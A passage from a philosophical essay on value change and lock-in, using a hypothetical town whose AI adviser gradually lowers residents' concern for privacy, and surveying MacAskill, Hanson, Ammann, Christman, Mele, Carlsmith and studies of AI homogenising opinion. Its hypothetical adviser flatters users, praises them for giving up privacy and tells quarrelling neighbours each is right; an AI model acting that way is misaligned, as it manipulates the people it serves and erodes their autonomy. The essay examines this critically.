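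A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests why cultural diversity might help. In their view, much moral progress has come from ideas spreading through a network of people who have different blind spots and point out one another's errors. They worry that a few AI systems producing huge amounts of similar text could dominate that network.

MacAskill also favours fairly free migration. He argues that when people leave one society for another, their move is some evidence that the second is better for them. Migration would be poor evidence about the town, because an adviser that flatters people might attract newcomers. Migration can also favour a society that depends on the one people are leaving. Suppose one country spends heavily on raising children, and another raises none but offers those children slightly pleasanter lives once they grow up. People would keep moving to the second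 country, although it couldn't exist without the first.

Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reproduces several practical proposals from MacAskill's book. One is for international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, as antitrust rules stop a company from dominating a market. Such a rule could conflict with free migration, since a country at its limit couldn't admit anyone else.

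Somebody would also have to enforce the rule. MacAskill acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit nations could also fix everyone's values, and that MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. The objection is strong against a world authority that manages cultures, but weaker against modest protections such as free speech, which many countries can uphold on their own.

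### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson thinks the world already has too little variety, mainly because he values replacement. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car, which stays on the road if its driver can see and steer well enough for the speed and the bends. A culture stays *adaptive*, meaning able to survive and grow, if variety and selection are strong enough to cope with changes in its surroundings and random changes in its norms. If variety and selection are too weak, the norms wander and nothing brings them back, which Hanson calls *cultural drift*.

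Hanson's argument is about norms that people can't easily change on their own, such as the age at which respectable people marry. He accepts that the world is good at improving things that individuals and firms can vary freely, including technology and business methods. He compares these to the features that vary within a biological species, and shared norms to the features that define the species. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, one of his premises is that selection between species matters more than selection within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

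According to Hanson, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures three hundred years ago. Their surroundings changed slowly, and when war, famine or disease destroyed a badly adapted culture, its neighbours moved in. Since then these cultures have merged, first into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace and wealth, cultures now rarely die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and activists, admired as heroes, keep changing norms for reasons mostly unrelated to survival.

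Hanson's clearest example of the result is falling fertility. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to nearly stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish, would eventually take over. He says they have been doubling every twenty years, and at that rate a group grows about 33,000-fold in three centuries. Its descendants, once rich and peaceful, might merge into a new world culture and drift too.

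*Our Big Oops* doesn't measure how similar the world's cultures have become. People who read the same newspapers and attend the same universities may still disagree deeply about religion or the family. Hanson also counts rising mental illness, heavy regulation and high spending on education as possible signs of drift, but each could have other causes. A steady trend in one direction across many countries looks more like a common response to something, such as wealth or contraception, than like random drift. Hanson partly allows for this, because he thinks some drift is a predictable return to older human tendencies that farming cultures suppressed.

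Even if Hanson is right, replacement would be too slow for the town. Differential fertility, which he thinks is the main form of selection left, takes centuries, and the town's rating for privacy fell by half in thirty years. His remedies would also do harm. Breaking the world into many small, insular cultures would slow innovation, and bringing back poverty, war and disease would be terrible, as he says himself.

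### Survival and goodness

Christiano worries that a community sheltered from competition could stay mistaken for longer, which is a more limited argument for competition. He would like people to be able to reflect without having to compete, but he calls competition a sanity check on their reflection and finds it scary to give up. For example, someone who never thinks about what to do with her resources currently tends to lose them to people who do.

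Christiano suggests that people sheltered from competition could keep some of this discipline voluntarily. They could look for choices that would make them lose in the outside world, then ask whether they still endorse those choices. The town's residents might discover that a town without their adviser would quickly overtake theirs in business. That would be a reason to look closely at the adviser, but the residents could reasonably decide they preferred their slower life. Christiano also suggests letting states compete in safer ways, such as by being good places to live.

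Competition between cultures can remove some errors. A culture with false beliefs about disease will lose people to disease, and one that can't keep promises will find it hard to trade. In these cases the same fault makes the culture both worse and less likely to last. But a cruel practice can make a culture stronger. Suppose 50 of 100 cultures use forced labour to build large armies, and the other 50 don't. If 90 per cent of the first group survive a century of wars and only 60 per cent of the second, 75 cultures are left and 45 of them, or 60 per cent, use forced labour. The practice has become more common although no one has found an argument in its favour.

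The survivors would probably approve of the outcome. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill says that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. In a passage Hanson quotes from his book, MacAskill denies that faster growth or higher fertility makes a society morally superior, and looks to reason, reflection and empathy for moral improvement. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts an evolutionary process that permanently wears away everything of value as a possible existential catastrophe.

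Hanson replies that people can't achieve anything through their descendants unless they have some. That is a good reason to care about survival, and a parent who values honesty has to consider whether honest families will last. But the same reasoning applies to a parent who values cruelty, so neither parent can use survival to judge which value is better.

### Whether AI is making people more alike

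If many cultures come to rely on the same few AI systems, the world could lose both critics and replacements. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one way this could happen. A group of people and one AI system all estimate the same number. Each person uses private measurements and the AI's estimate, which is itself based on everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and the cycle repeats.

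If there are N − 1 people, the AI trusts each of them to degree λ₁ and each of them trusts the AI to degree λ₂, the group ends up confident of a false answer whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

With 100 people, it is enough for both degrees of trust to be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting someone else's estimate as much as one's own. With 1,000 people, about 0.03 would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model assumes a true answer, which a question about values may not have.

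Qiu and colleagues also looked for narrowing in nearly 838,000 real conversations between people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary. It also concerns what people typed to a chatbot, which may differ from what they valued.

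Using several companies' models might not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For 79 per cent of the requests, 50 answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

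Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still had a similarity above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. In the original study, answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. About 80 per cent of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, and 90 per cent of those in the original data, compared time to a river.

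People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so we can't tell whether models' answers are less varied than people's without asking people too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this on a small scale but suspected that most of the supposedly human answers came from AI. They faced the same shortage of people unexposed to AI that METR found among programmers.

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) compares short stories and scientific hypotheses from people working alone, people working with AI, and AI alone. AI generally improved quality, but the collection became less varied as more people used AI, especially if they simply copied its answers. More detailed back-and-forth with the AI and a mixture of models reduced this loss.

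Their formula for variety also suggests how a loss could go unnoticed at first. If a fraction x of people use AI, the average difference between two pieces of work is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where H is the average difference between two pieces by people working alone, A is that between two pieces made with AI, and M is that between one of each. Suppose H is 0.6, A is 0.2 and M is 0.7. Variety is 0.6 when nobody uses AI and rises slightly, to about 0.61, when a tenth of people do, because the first users produce something new. It falls to 0.55 when half of them use it and to 0.2 when everyone does. Someone who checked only at the beginning would conclude that AI had made the town more varied.

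AI can also change the position a writer takes. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI model. Essays that took neither side were nearly 70 per cent more common among heavy users of the model. People chose how much to use it, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. That can't explain a second result. When three models revised 86 student essays from 2021, they pushed the essays in a common direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and went in many directions.

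When people all change in the same direction, they may be moving toward one culture. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 118 Indians and Americans in which AI suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western way. Style can change without much else changing, though. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which the writing became more uniform but its core content stayed the same.

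Some studies find little or no narrowing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes AI agents as varied in their methods but consistent in their findings. Rahman and colleagues found that participants moved towards personal interests after talking to a chatbot, but detected no convergence in the order of participants' values or in the advice they wrote. By the last round, however, participants who had talked to a chatbot differed less from one another in how strongly they put some values above others. With 50 people in each condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest convergence.

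Measures of variety miss any change that everyone shares, as do comparisons between the islands. If every resident's rating for privacy had fallen by 40 points, the ratings would be as varied as they were in the first year.

Variety may still make a group harder to influence. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which a neutral AI system moved opinion more in groups of similar people than in mixed ones. If real groups behave the same way, a town that lost some of its variety would become easier for the adviser to change further.

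### What preservation costs

Cultural variety has often come with violence. MacAskill admires the era of the Hundred Schools of Thought in ancient China, when many philosophies competed. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* points out that historians also call it the Warring States period, and that the Italian Renaissance was both intellectually rich and constantly at war. War may not be necessary for variety, but both periods lacked an empire that could have imposed peace or a single doctrine.

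Preserving a culture can also harm people inside it. A village that forbids girls to learn to read might be a useful critic of the town's adviser, but preserving its customs for that reason would keep the girls from learning to read. Mill thought outsiders shouldn't force such a community to change, provided it attacked nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. The right to leave protects an adult with money and somewhere to go much better than it protects a child. In 1972 the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make Amish parents send their children to school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas, dissenting in part, argued that the Court should have considered what the children wanted.

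Outside support can also stop a culture from developing. If the town pays the village to keep its old customs, villagers who try to change them put everyone's income at risk. The payments will probably strengthen whichever elders the town treats as authorities on the customs. After thirty years the village would be more a record of an old way of life than an experiment in living, and some villagers might be performing customs they no longer believed in. The town would do better to protect the villagers' ability to run their own affairs, including their freedom to abandon the customs that made the village useful.

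### When a foreign objection is informative

An outsider may object to the town only because she is used to something else. Suppose a nearby monastery rates privacy at 95. Its monks disapprove of the town now that it rates privacy at 40, but they also disapproved when it rated privacy at 80, and they would disapprove of nearly any change there. If they object to 90 per cent of corruptions and 90 per cent of improvements, their objection leaves the probability of corruption at 0.2.

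A port down the coast may be more useful. Its people got on well with the town in the first year and have accepted many of the town's changes since. If they object to half of all corruptions and a fifth of all improvements, their objection raises the probability that a change is a corruption from 0.2 to about 0.38. Nobody knows the real rates, but the town's archive may show what the port has objected to before. An objection that appeared only after the town changed, from people who don't object to everything, deserves more attention than a long-standing disagreement.

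The reasons people in the port give also matter. The town's residents may not care if they are told that privacy is sacred. But if people in the port have found that the adviser tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that she is in the right, residents who still care about honesty can check this without adopting the port's values. Servants or children in the town, who had no safe way to make the complaint themselves, might also confirm it in private.

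Objections from several very different cultures are stronger evidence if those cultures reached them separately, because they are then less likely to share the same errors. The town should also ask what the critics stand to gain, because the port might be selling an adviser of its own. If the port's officials used the town's adviser to help draft their complaint, it may be milder than one written without it.

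## Which causes make a change of values illegitimate

The monks, the port and the town may never agree on how much privacy matters, but they might still agree that something went wrong if the adviser flattered people into caring less about it. Judging a value change by its causes is appealing because nobody has to decide whether 80 or 40 is the better rating, only whether people moved from one to the other in an acceptable way.

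AI safety researcher Nora Ammann calls value changes legitimate or illegitimate in roughly the sense those words have in politics, where a voter can accept an election as legitimate and still dislike the winner. Her main examples are three people who all come to love jazz:

- Daniel finds jazz boring and falls asleep at a concert, but a friend loves it and he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it too.
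- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz. The cult uses coercive persuasion and mind-altering drugs to make its members love it.
- Finley has no particular opinion about jazz. A recommender system keeps showing Finley videos about it, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

Loving jazz is harmless, so if something is wrong in Elsa's case, it must be how she came to love it. Ammann argues that Daniel directed his own change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings freely, but after that the cult's methods took away most of her control. Finley is harder to classify. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz either, and the company built its recommender mainly to make money.

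The town's residents are most like Finley. They asked the adviser about money, marriage and difficult neighbours, and their view of privacy changed along the way. Ammann accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she offers her criterion as a starting point. The criterion has two parts, directing a change and being able to correct its course. An older debate about *autonomy*, or self-government, shows that a person can have one without the other.

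### Resisting the process

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman starts from the fact that "no person is self-made" and asks when a person's desires are nevertheless her own. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions he proposed. In outline, they are:

1. The person didn't resist the development of the desire when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended to it.
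2. Her lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Elsa's love of jazz fails the second condition if the drugs kept her from thinking about what was happening. Suppose the town's adviser praised a resident whenever she left her door open, and she never noticed the pattern. If she would have started closing the door once she noticed, her new ease about privacy isn't her own by the first condition, even though she never resisted.

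Much influence goes unnoticed, so the answer often depends on what someone would have done had they noticed it. The philosopher Ben Colburn, whom Franklin and colleagues cite, also thinks covert influence violates autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand why they have their preferences. But it is hard to establish what a resident would have done thirty years ago, and she may not know either. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman worries that an account of autonomy based on self-reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

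Christman later changed his test. According to Weimer's *Beyond History* (2009), the newer version depends partly on whether a person would feel alienated from a desire after sustained reflection on how she acquired it. Weimer objects that the person's present state of mind determines the answer, so the test will work poorly for people whom manipulators have remade. The original version suits the town better because it concerns resistance during the change, when residents still had some of their older values.

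Christman also argues that someone could autonomously want to form her choices through any process that a critic says destroys autonomy. On his approach, if Elsa had studied the cult's methods and joined because she wanted them to work on her, her love of jazz could be her own.

### The same mind with a different history

Suppose two people have exactly the same values, beliefs and habits of thought. One developed hers in the ordinary way, but brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. The philosopher Alfred Mele uses a case like this to argue that autonomy depends partly on a person's past. If only the first person's values are her own, the reason must be the difference in their histories, because their minds are now alike.

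One reply is that the minds must differ in some way, for instance that the brainwashed woman can no longer question her values. Weimer thinks brainwashers could leave that ability intact and make the implanted values so central to her identity that she mostly uses them to judge the rest of her life and seldom examines them.

Harry Frankfurt denies that history matters. He holds that people are responsible for what they do if they want to be moved by the desires that move them. A drug addict who is glad to be an addict meets this condition, even though he couldn't stop if he tried. Taylor Cyr calls this view "structuralist" because it depends only on how a person's mind is organised when she acts. Frankfurt applies this view even to victims of the most invasive manipulation.

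Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, reaches a similar conclusion about one of Mele's examples, in which manipulators secretly turn a woman, Beth, into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If Beth then maliciously injures someone, Talbert thinks blaming her is reasonable because she acts from real ill will. That may be right, but the visitor to the town isn't looking for someone to blame. She could hold a resident responsible for reading his neighbour's letters and still think the adviser had wronged the resident by making him someone who would do that.

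A structural account can't help the visitor detect corruption. If residents wholeheartedly endorse their new view of privacy, they count as holding it autonomously whatever the adviser did, so the visitor would again be relying on their approval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that manipulation can taint people's judgments about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. Testing those judgments by further judgments leads to an infinite regress. Checking whether a person's values fit together doesn't help either because, as Christman points out, someone could manipulate a person's entire life in a coherent way.

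In Mele's own theory, two conditions together help to show that a person is in effect compelled to have a value. The first is that she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities to control her mental life, such as her ability to assess her values critically. The second is that, because of this, she is practically unable to get rid of it. Elsa probably meets both conditions. A resident who had heard the adviser's arguments and thought them over would not meet the first, even if the arguments were bad.

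A person can also lose control of a change she was directing herself. In another of Mele's cases, an addiction specialist called Alice decides after careful thought to become addicted to heroin so she can experience its effects directly. She later realises that this is more dangerous than she had thought and wants to stop, but can't. Weimer concludes that a person has to both acquire and maintain a value autonomously.

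In response to Alice's case, Mele suggested that a person loses autonomy over a desire if she can't get rid of it and rationally judges that she should. Alice has lost autonomy over her addiction because she still objects to it. A resident who could no longer bring herself to care about privacy, but had no wish to, would still count as autonomous by this test.

### Wanting only what is available

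Values can also change without a manipulator. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable as his model for *adaptive preferences*, which people form by unconsciously adjusting what they want to what they can get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses them as one way oppression may undermine autonomy. For example, a woman who has never had the chance to study might come to feel she wouldn't have enjoyed it.

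Elster contrasts adaptive preferences with *character planning*, in which people deliberately change what they want. A pianist who is losing her hearing might try to grow fond of gardening. She too ends up wanting what she can have, but she knows what she is doing and why.

Adaptive preferences could explain much of the fall from 80 to 40. Once the adviser was listening in every room, residents couldn't have much privacy, and wanting it only made them unhappy, so they may have stopped wanting it. This could have happened without the adviser flattering anyone or mentioning privacy. To check, the town could give some residents rooms without the adviser for a year. If their concern for privacy returned, the lack of opportunity for it had probably been suppressing it. If it didn't, they might have changed their minds for other reasons, or a year might be too short.

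### Aspiring to new values

*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that may seem to show that no one can direct a change in her own values. If a new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what she valued all along. If it doesn't follow from them, she can't have brought it about herself.

Callard's answer is *aspiration*, in which a person works towards a value she doesn't yet fully grasp. She measures herself against the person she hopes to become, and gradually understands that person better. Daniel can't yet hear what is good about jazz, but he suspects he isn't hearing it properly and keeps trying. Friends and teachers can help him, but he has to do the work himself.

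Aspiration usually leaves traces, such as effort, false starts and a wish to be further along. Residents' letters and diaries might show whether many of them were ever trying to care less about privacy. Even if they were, the result could still be bad, since a recruit who longs to be as serene as the cult's elders is aspiring too. And because the later self sets the standard, a resident who aspired to worry less about privacy would measure her success by the standards of someone who worries less.

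### A novel, a machine and a home town

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes cases that are harder than Elsa's. In one, a novel regularly turns readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist who learns that the novel would do the same to her may consider this brainwashing, but she knows that after reading it she would think it had shown her a more compelling vision of life.

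The altruist can choose whether to open the book and can put it down at any time, so the change looks legitimate by Ammann's criterion. It doesn't obviously bypass her ability to think critically, so Mele's conditions don't rule it out either. Under Christman's conditions, the answer may depend on timing, because she might resist on the first page if she saw where the book was leading her, but no longer resist by the middle. Books often change people's values, so it is reasonable to accept the novel as a legitimate influence, but then a legitimate process could turn every altruist in town into an egoist.

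In another of Carlsmith's cases, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to see bliss as the highest good. The machine gives their brains a strong reward, but the same kind of reward as travel, good food or love. Their new value could be an addiction, or they could have discovered how good such experiences are. It would help to know whether they can leave the machine for a month and think it over, but that wouldn't settle the question, because people in love can't easily step away like that either, and few would call their love illegitimate.

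Carlsmith also considers a general test by which an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who can convince an audience of anything probably isn't doing it by giving good reasons. The persuasive chatbot that Teng and colleagues studied looks a little suspect by this test, because it made people more lenient about some acts and stricter about others. There may have been good arguments for both, though. The town could test its adviser by having it argue for more privacy in one district and less in another. If it succeeded equally in both, the quality of its arguments probably wouldn't be the reason.

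Love of one's home town fails the test, yet nobody thinks it is brainwashing. A woman who loves the town she grew up in would probably have loved a different one if her parents had lived there. The younger residents' relaxed attitude to privacy may be similar, since they might have grown attached to whatever arrangements they were born into.

The egoist novel, however, passes the test, because a book with a different message wouldn't have the same effect. Carlsmith fears there may be other ideas that can take people over because of their content. He also points out that the usual reason for the test is that a process that works for any message is a poor guide to the truth. That reason doesn't apply if there is no independent truth about what is valuable.

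A better test might be whether a person keeps a value after learning where it came from. The woman can admit that she would have loved another town and still love this one, whereas someone who learns that a speaker could just as easily have convinced her of the opposite might reconsider. But this test is close to Christman's later one and has the same weakness, because a thoroughly manipulated person might not be troubled by what she learns.

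The purpose of the influence may matter as well. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) points out that someone who looks outside and sees rain changes her view because of something external but loses no autonomy. The paper contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophy, its model for changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. It describes recommender systems as largely automated rhetoric. On this view, the visitor should find out whether the company designed the adviser to lead residents to particular conclusions. A company that only wanted satisfied customers might still have changed the residents' values by accident.

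Some cases are clear enough for working rules. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, a chatbot doesn't distort a user's values if, for example, it helps her put into words values she already held, corrects a factual mistake that her moral view depended on, or offers a perspective that she considers while forming her own conclusions.

The rules also require that the distortion come from the AI's influence within the interaction under review. This requirement suits a study of separate conversations, but it would miss what happened in the town. If a resident talked to the adviser once a day and her rating fell by one and a third points a year, each conversation would have lowered it by less than 0.004 points on average.

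### Good changes by bad routes

Ammann imagines a button that would turn everyone in the world against war. Pressing it would be illegitimate by her criterion, unless the button worked through some sophisticated process that made the change legitimate for everyone involved. One commenter on her work argues that some illegitimate changes are acceptable anyway. A person might wisely accept a change that she couldn't correct once it had begun, just as she might cross a hanging bridge even if stopping halfway would be dangerous. The commenter would allow this if both her present self and a better-informed version of her endorsed the change.

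Ammann sees the appeal of this but doubts that anyone can know what the better-informed self would endorse, or even that there is only one such self. She accepts that insisting on legitimacy means missing some good changes, but thinks giving it up could lead to much worse outcomes.

This policy is reasonable in a world where many people would like to press buttons of their own, but it can do great harm. If someone had been able to hypnotise every slaveholder into freeing the people he enslaved, it would have been monstrous to refuse on the grounds that slaveholders should direct their own moral development, because the freedom of the enslaved people mattered too. Hypnosis would still have been an illegitimate way to change the slaveholders' values, even though it would have been right to use it.

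How much the visitor learns from discovering manipulation therefore depends on her standard. If she judges by process, manipulation is enough to make the change a corruption. If she judges by where good reflection would have led, it is only evidence. Suppose manipulation plays a part in 60 per cent of corruptions and 15 per cent of improvements. Finding it would raise her probability of corruption from 0.2 to

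(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5.

A good process can also have a bad result. Residents might reason carefully, under no pressure, and conclude that strangers' suffering doesn't matter. Some philosophers would rule out certain results by also restricting what a person can value, for instance by requiring that an autonomous person can recognise certain moral norms. But then the visitor would have to decide which norms are correct, and she was examining causes to avoid that kind of question.

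### First values

Nobody chooses their first values, and later choices depend on them, so if values had to be self-chosen to be legitimate, no values would be legitimate. For example, Daniel decided to give jazz another chance, but he didn't choose to be the kind of person who trusts a friend's taste.

Garnett (2015) discusses a related argument about free will. If people can be free even when natural forces determine everything they do, as many philosophers think, it is hard to explain why being controlled by another person should make them unfree. Some conclude that no one in such a world is free, manipulated or not. Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* contrasts two explanations of why brainwashed people seem unfree. One is that they lack ultimate control over their actions, and the other is that manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities.

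Judging by causes won't help the visitor if the problem is a lack of ultimate control, because the first-year residents lacked it too. Frightening advertisements for locks may have contributed to their 80. A commenter on Ammann's work observes that powerful people have long shaped others' values for their own ends, for example by stirring up aggressive nationalism. It is more useful to look for damaged capacities, because not everyone's are damaged. The visitor could test whether residents can still follow an argument against their own view, or imagine living differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the similar idea that people whose education left them unable to question their attitudes are governed by their "programmers".

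It may also matter whether a manipulator is behind the change, because a manipulator can respond to resistance. An adviser that benefits when residents leave their doors open can try a new tactic each time a resident closes hers, whereas bad weather doesn't adapt when people buy umbrellas. The adviser's changing tactics make it harder for her to correct the change in her values.

Cyr discusses a story by Greg Egan, "Reasons to Be Cheerful", in which a man who can no longer enjoy anything receives an artificial set of tastes based on the brains of thousands of dead strangers. He has to build a life from these tastes and comes to see his situation as not so different from everybody else's. Ammann's criterion fits his case well if it applies to what people can do with the values they are given. It is harder to apply to the younger half of the town, who grew up with the adviser. A small child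 can't direct her own upbringing, so the most the visitor can ask is whether it left her able to revise her values later. Ammann leaves parenting and education as test cases for future work.

### Whole societies

So far these criteria concern individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy, autonomy in this sense isn't a property of groups or peoples. A town has no single point of view from which to dimly sense a new value and work towards it.

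The town's change may not be legitimate even if every resident's change was, because people can each choose freely and together produce something nobody chose. Suppose each household installs the adviser for its own good reasons. Once all of them have, residents have nowhere left to talk unrecorded, and those who valued such places may adapt to losing them.

Requiring the whole town to direct its own changes would be too strict. Drift is undirected by definition, so the requirement would make all drift illegitimate, including drift for the better. The Dutch didn't set out to revise their sexual morals when the contraceptive pill arrived, but many people think the result was an improvement.

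Asking whether a change can be corrected makes more sense for a society. The visitor can find out whether residents may criticise the adviser in public, whether a vote could remove it from some rooms, and whether a household can manage without it. Similarly, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that when AI systems make decisions for a society, people must be able to challenge the important ones through recognised procedures, and that a decision made without due process lacks legitimacy even if it is correct. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. The town could agree, for example, that an adviser on money and marriage shouldn't praise people for leaving their doors open.

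Procedures of this kind protect some residents better than others. If 900 of 1,000 vote to have the adviser in every public building, the town has followed a recognised procedure and can reverse its decision next year. The other 100 have to live with a change they opposed, and some of them may gradually stop wanting what they can no longer have and vote with the majority next time. The town could also hold the vote every year and never come close to reversing the decision. The visitor would then have to work out whether people were free to change course and content not to, or had lost the ability to want to.

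## Whether judging causes escapes the shared corruption

Suppose the company has kept every conversation, and the visitor finds that over thirty years the adviser praised residents 40,000 times for leaving a door open and never for closing one. A resident who rates privacy at 20 and a monk who rates it at 95 can both check the records and get the same number. The main hope behind judging a change by its causes is that people whose values have changed can still read and count, so they may be able to find out what changed them.

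They then have to decide whether 40,000 compliments were an acceptable influence. Residents in the first year might have called them manipulation, but those who grew up with them may call them encouragement. Which causes are acceptable is a question of value, and the adviser may have changed the residents' answer to it along with their view of privacy. Any further standard they use to settle the matter may also have come from the adviser.

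*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) describes a similar regress for designers of AI systems. Suppose an argument convinces a designer that all her values are badly mistaken. She might tell the system to follow whatever moral theory is true, instead of her own values. But her judgment that this is the right instruction is one of the values the argument calls into doubt.

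### When the standard survives

The regress matters only if the influence also changed the standard people use to judge causes. Thirty years of compliments about doors may not have changed their views on flattery. To find out, the visitor could describe another town, where an adviser praises people for closing their doors. If residents object to that adviser but excuse their own, they still have a standard against flattery and aren't applying it to themselves. If they excuse both, the adviser may have changed the standard, or the town may always have been lenient about flattery.

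The first-year residents could also have fixed the standard in advance, for instance with a rule that the adviser must never praise anyone for giving up privacy. An auditor in the thirtieth year wouldn't have to agree with the rule to apply it, just as an atheist can check whether a kitchen is kosher. A rule about countable acts would be more reliable than a rule against "undue influence", because people's understanding of that phrase can drift. But a narrow rule is easier to get around, since the adviser could show approval through its tone of voice. The first-year residents might also have chosen a bad rule.

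Cultures that disagree about privacy may still agree about flattery. Suppose a commune near the town rates privacy at 5 and welcomes the fall to 40, but condemns the compliments. Its objection is more informative than the monastery's, because the commune likes the result and so had a motive to excuse the method. The agreement would be weaker evidence if the commune had learned its views about flattery from the same adviser, or if the two communities used the word "manipulation" for different things.

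Identifying what caused a change in values may itself require a value judgment. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* points out that if moral truths exist and people sometimes believe them because they recognise them, an explanation that cites only scientific causes is incomplete. A resident might say she stopped caring about privacy because she realised it mattered less than she had thought. Whether that explanation is correct depends partly on how much privacy matters, so the visitor could agree with her on everything in the records and still disagree about what changed her mind.

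### Arguments from origins

A *debunking argument* uses a belief's origin to undermine the support for that belief. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

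Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form, which in the town would be:

- *Causal premise*: residents believe that privacy matters little because the adviser praised them for open doors.
- *Epistemic premise*: the adviser's praise is "off track", meaning that it doesn't depend on how much privacy really matters.
- *Conclusion*: the residents' belief is unjustified.

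The causal premise requires more than an irrelevant factor in a belief's history, since every belief has one. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity. Kahane requires that the off-track cause exclude any causes that do track the truth. If the compliments only prompted residents to think about privacy, and they then found good reasons to care less about it, the argument fails.

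The conclusion is only that the residents lack support for thinking privacy doesn't matter much, and that belief could still be true. Kahane also argues that these arguments assume there are objective truths about value, since otherwise there would be nothing for a cause to track. They are therefore more useful to a visitor who judges the town by moral truth than to one who judges it by its first-year values.

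The best-known debunking arguments concern evolution, which has influenced every human judge. Sharon Street argues that natural selection significantly shaped people's values, and that there is no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped their ancestors reproduce. People's values would then be extremely unlikely to match those truths. Street concludes that moral facts must depend on people's attitudes. In *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, Hopster (2018) holds that the strength of such arguments depends on the details of how moral judgments evolved, which are much harder to establish than the contents of a company's records.

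Kahane quotes Parfit's point that if evolution would have led everyone to hold an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that everyone holds it is no reason to think it justified. This is the argument against relying on the town's approval, applied to the whole species. Kahane thinks Parfit is too cautious, because some values rest only on intuition and may have no support left once an argument has undermined that intuition.

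### Cohen's university

Elga's scholar, who tossed a coin between Oxford and Harvard, resembles a real philosopher, G. A. Cohen. Vavova recounts in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) that Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those from Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. The distinction is between sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and sentences whose truth also depends on the world. Cohen was disturbed to think that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, although having studied there was no reason to think it sound.

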